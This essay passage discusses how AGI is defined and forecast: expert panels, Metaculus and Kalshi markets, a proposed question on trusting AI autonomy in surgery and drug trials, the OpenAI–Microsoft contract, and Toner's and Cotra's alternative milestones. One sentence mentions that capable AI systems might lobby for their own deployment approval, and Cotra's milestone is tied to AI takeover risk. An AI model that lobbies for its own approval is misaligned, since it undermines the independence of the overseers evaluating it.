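The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of experts, uses a much stricter definition than Metaculus does. An AGI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a standard no individual comes close to meeting. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term predictions.

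Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, with the panel itself judging whether AGI exists. Suppose an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and her median date is 2050 if it does. She then gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so her overall median is later. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate her confidence.

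### How much disagreement is about definitions?

The institute's forecast of 2050 is about 20 years later than Metaculus's date for general AI, but the difference in definition can't explain the whole gap. Different people made the two forecasts, and the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before Astra's release.

Comparing one group's forecasts under different definitions is more informative. Changing the definition moved Metaculus's forecast by about three years, and Shane Legg expects three to six years between his "minimal" and "full" AGI. AI researchers' forecasts for different definitions are 69 years apart, but that gap looks partly like a mistake, since their answers are hard to reconcile with each other.

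Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting site needs criteria someone can check, which usually means a narrower target than what people mean by AGI. Narrower targets are easier to hit, so these sites probably give earlier dates than a survey with a broad definition would.

Some forecasts are about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first time a capability exists, its use in widely available products, and its measurable effects on society. Computer scientists usually predict when the capability will exist, while economists usually predict its effects. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

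But people would still disagree a lot even with a perfect definition. The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems are about as well defined as a target can be. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in 2025 whether AI would solve one by 2040, a quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause only some of the disagreement about AGI, and that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data.

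The definition can still affect decisions. Sarma and colleagues cite exercises in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations for a world with AGI varied widely depending on what they thought AGI was and how much warning they expected. A government expecting systems that only pass exams will prepare differently from one expecting systems that can run a company.

### What would a trust-based forecast add?

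None of these questions is about when we would be right to let AI act alone in high-stakes work. A credible statement by the developer is enough to resolve the easier Metaculus question. A forecast based on trust would also have to include the time needed to collect evidence and get permission.

Suppose a robot can first remove gallbladders as safely as a surgeon in 2031, but testers can't know this yet. If staged trials take three years, a regulator takes another year, and hospitals and insurers then need a year to agree on who pays for mistakes, the robot could first operate without supervision in 2036. A forecast based only on performance would give the date as 2031. These durations are invented, but such delays do happen. For example, nine months after Utah's prescription pilot was announced, doctors were still approving every renewal.

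AI could also shorten the delay by simulating rare emergencies or helping to analyse a trial. Sarma and colleagues mention that very capable systems might strategically help with their own deployment, but a system that had lobbied for its own approval would deserve closer checking.

Forecasters could use a question like this one:

*When will a single AI system first have permission to do at least two of these jobs for the public, with no more checking than a licensed professional gets?*

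- remove a gallbladder, from the first cut to the last stitch
- diagnose adults in general practice and start their treatment
- design and run a phase 2 drug trial, including deciding whether to stop it

The question also needs some conditions:

1. A national regulator has given permission for ordinary use, so trials and temporary exemptions don't count.
2. The system has worked for at least a year, and independent auditors have compared its serious failures with those of professionals who had similar cases.
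3. The audit shows, with 95% confidence, that the system's serious failures are no more common than the professionals'.
4. The same underlying model does both jobs, though it can use different tools.
5. If the system refers more than a tenth of its cases to people, it doesn't qualify for that job.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a serious failure or a similar case. *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group that makes the subjective judgments a question requires. The council could include a surgeon, a statistician and a patient representative, and it should publish its reasons.

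The forecast would depend a lot on how many jobs must qualify. If each of three jobs has a 50% chance of qualifying by 2045, independently of the others, the chance is 87.5% that at least one qualifies, 50% that at least two do, and 12.5% that all three do. The chances wouldn't be independent, though, because better models would help with every job and one scandal could delay them all.

One objection is that this question measures permission rather than trustworthiness. Forecasters could also answer a second version that drops the first condition, so that a system could qualify with results from closely watched trials. The gap between the two forecasts would show how much delay they expected from institutions. A short gap would suggest that safety was the main obstacle, and a long one would suggest law or politics.

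### Betting on an announcement

In some prediction markets, people bet only on whether a company will say it has AGI, which avoids the need to define it. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, any company can qualify in one such market on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events, but it must officially and explicitly announce that it has achieved AGI. Phrases like "near-AGI" and "AGI-like" don't count. The prices implied a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

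Traders gave an announcement a good chance before 2029 but added only two percentage points for the whole of 2030, which would be strange as a forecast of capability. If they thought AI would keep improving, they presumably expected a company to make the announcement soon or to have reasons not to make it at all.

A separate Kalshi market covers only OpenAI. Its outcome depends on whether OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the source for checking this. In April 2026, prices shown on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

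The claims of September 2026 were a good test of this approach. Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave only his personal opinion that AGI had arrived, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia was talking about another company's model, so neither statement clearly satisfies Kalshi's wording. If OpenAI had issued a press release saying "OpenAI has achieved AGI", people could have won their bets even if the model had not changed.

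Such markets therefore help predict what companies will say, which could matter to investors, but they are weak evidence about what AI can do. Metaculus has asked similar questions. One was whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and OpenAI did not. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave only a 1% chance that a major laboratory would claim AGI that year.

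A company's employees also have an unfair advantage in bets on its next announcement. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies were scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. An employee who helps write the announcement could also influence the result.

### AGI in a contract

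OpenAI and Microsoft had much more money at stake than these traders. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

In December 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI. The threshold was $100 billion in profits, according to METR's survey of definitions. This is a sensible way to make a contract enforceable, because an accountant can check profits more easily than general intelligence, but it is a very poor way to find out what a system can do.

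Suppose two companies sell equally good systems that can do all of an accountant's work. If competition forces them to sell at cost, neither makes a profit, so neither has AGI under a definition based on profit. If one company then goes bankrupt, the other can raise its prices and might reach the profit threshold a few years later with the same system. A company could also reach the threshold by selling adverts next to a mediocre chatbot.

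Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed another economic test: world growth of 10% a year. This is a better test than one company's profits because it includes benefits that go to customers, but it also depends on how quickly the world adopts AI. Metaculus forecasters expect average growth of about 7.4% five years after AGI, although only 35 people had made a forecast. If they are right, the world could have AGI for five years and still not meet Nadella's test.

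In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This is fairer than letting one side decide, but the panel could settle a dispute about evidence more easily than one about what the parties meant by AGI. The experts would still need a definition to apply, and the one in OpenAI's charter wouldn't help them much because it leaves so much open.

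Microsoft and OpenAI also made their contract depend less on whether AGI has been reached. They extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models developed after AGI. A fixed date is easy for both companies to verify. In other contracts, lawyers could replace the word AGI with a measurable event, such as a named regulator's approval of a product.

### Dropping or splitting the term

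These problems lead some people to give up on the term. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She thinks the term was useful when no AI system came close to any of them, because it pointed toward something much more general than a spam filter. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

Toner attributes the confusion over definitions to AI's uneven abilities. If AI had improved smoothly, systems might have met the various definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Instead, one person may use "AGI" for a chatbot with tools while another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and they can argue at length before noticing the difference.

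Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), don't expect any level of AI capability to transform the economy immediately, because people take a long time to adapt their work to new technology. They conclude that a declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments no particular reason to act. Their argument is mostly convincing about the economy, but Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities might matter before a system is widely used. A contract can also give a declaration immediate effects.

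Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has dismissed AGI as an irrelevant marketing term. He may be right, but OpenAI did a lot to promote the term.

Toner recommends replacing "AGI" with words that say what the speaker means. Someone who only means that AI could become much better can say that, or use "superintelligence", which is still distant enough to be a useful direction. Someone who expects a sudden change should name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. Her suggestions include AI that fully automates AI research, which might make progress much faster, and AI as adaptable as people, which might put many of them permanently out of work.

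The AI Futures group forecasts when an AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, a narrower milestone than AGI that it calls the "automated coder". This is easier to judge than AGI because it involves one kind of work at one kind of employer. People could still disagree about whether it had been reached if the company kept some programmers to check the AI's work. Sarma and colleagues suggest intermediate signs, such as systems that complete several-week software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research.

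In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes a far more demanding milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population" of AI systems, robots, factories and power stations that could keep making more AI systems even if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, make chips and cope with unexpected shortages. Cotra wrote in early 2026 that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

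This milestone depends on deployment, so an AI that could run a power station counts for little if people still run all the power stations. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work quickly once they can. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years, since their industry is lightly regulated and adopts new technology readily. Surgery is neither lightly regulated nor quick to adopt new technology, so a forecast for trusted AI surgeons should probably allow for a longer delay.

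Cotra's milestone also helps expose disagreement about what AGI means. She suspects that many people who say we already have AGI would find her ten-year forecast crazy, which suggests that they mean something much weaker by the term. But nobody can test self-sufficiency by removing the humans. Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few jobs and it isn't clear whether the AIs could manage without them. That makes her milestone better for thinking about the risk of an AI takeover than for settling a bet.

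The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that a vague term can still give a direction, just as someone driving from Edinburgh to London can choose the right motorway without a street address. Toner thinks the term "AGI" worked well when AGI was far away. She and Irving disagree about whether it is now close enough to require a more precise term.

How precise the definition must be depends on which kind of AGI someone has in mind. Under performance definitions, people already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so they need a precise definition. No AI system is close to doing surgery and drug development with nobody checking, so a rough one is still enough for discussing progress toward that. People who mean this kind of AGI would be easier to understand, though, if they called it something like "trusted autonomy" instead of using the same word as people who think AGI arrived in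 2023.
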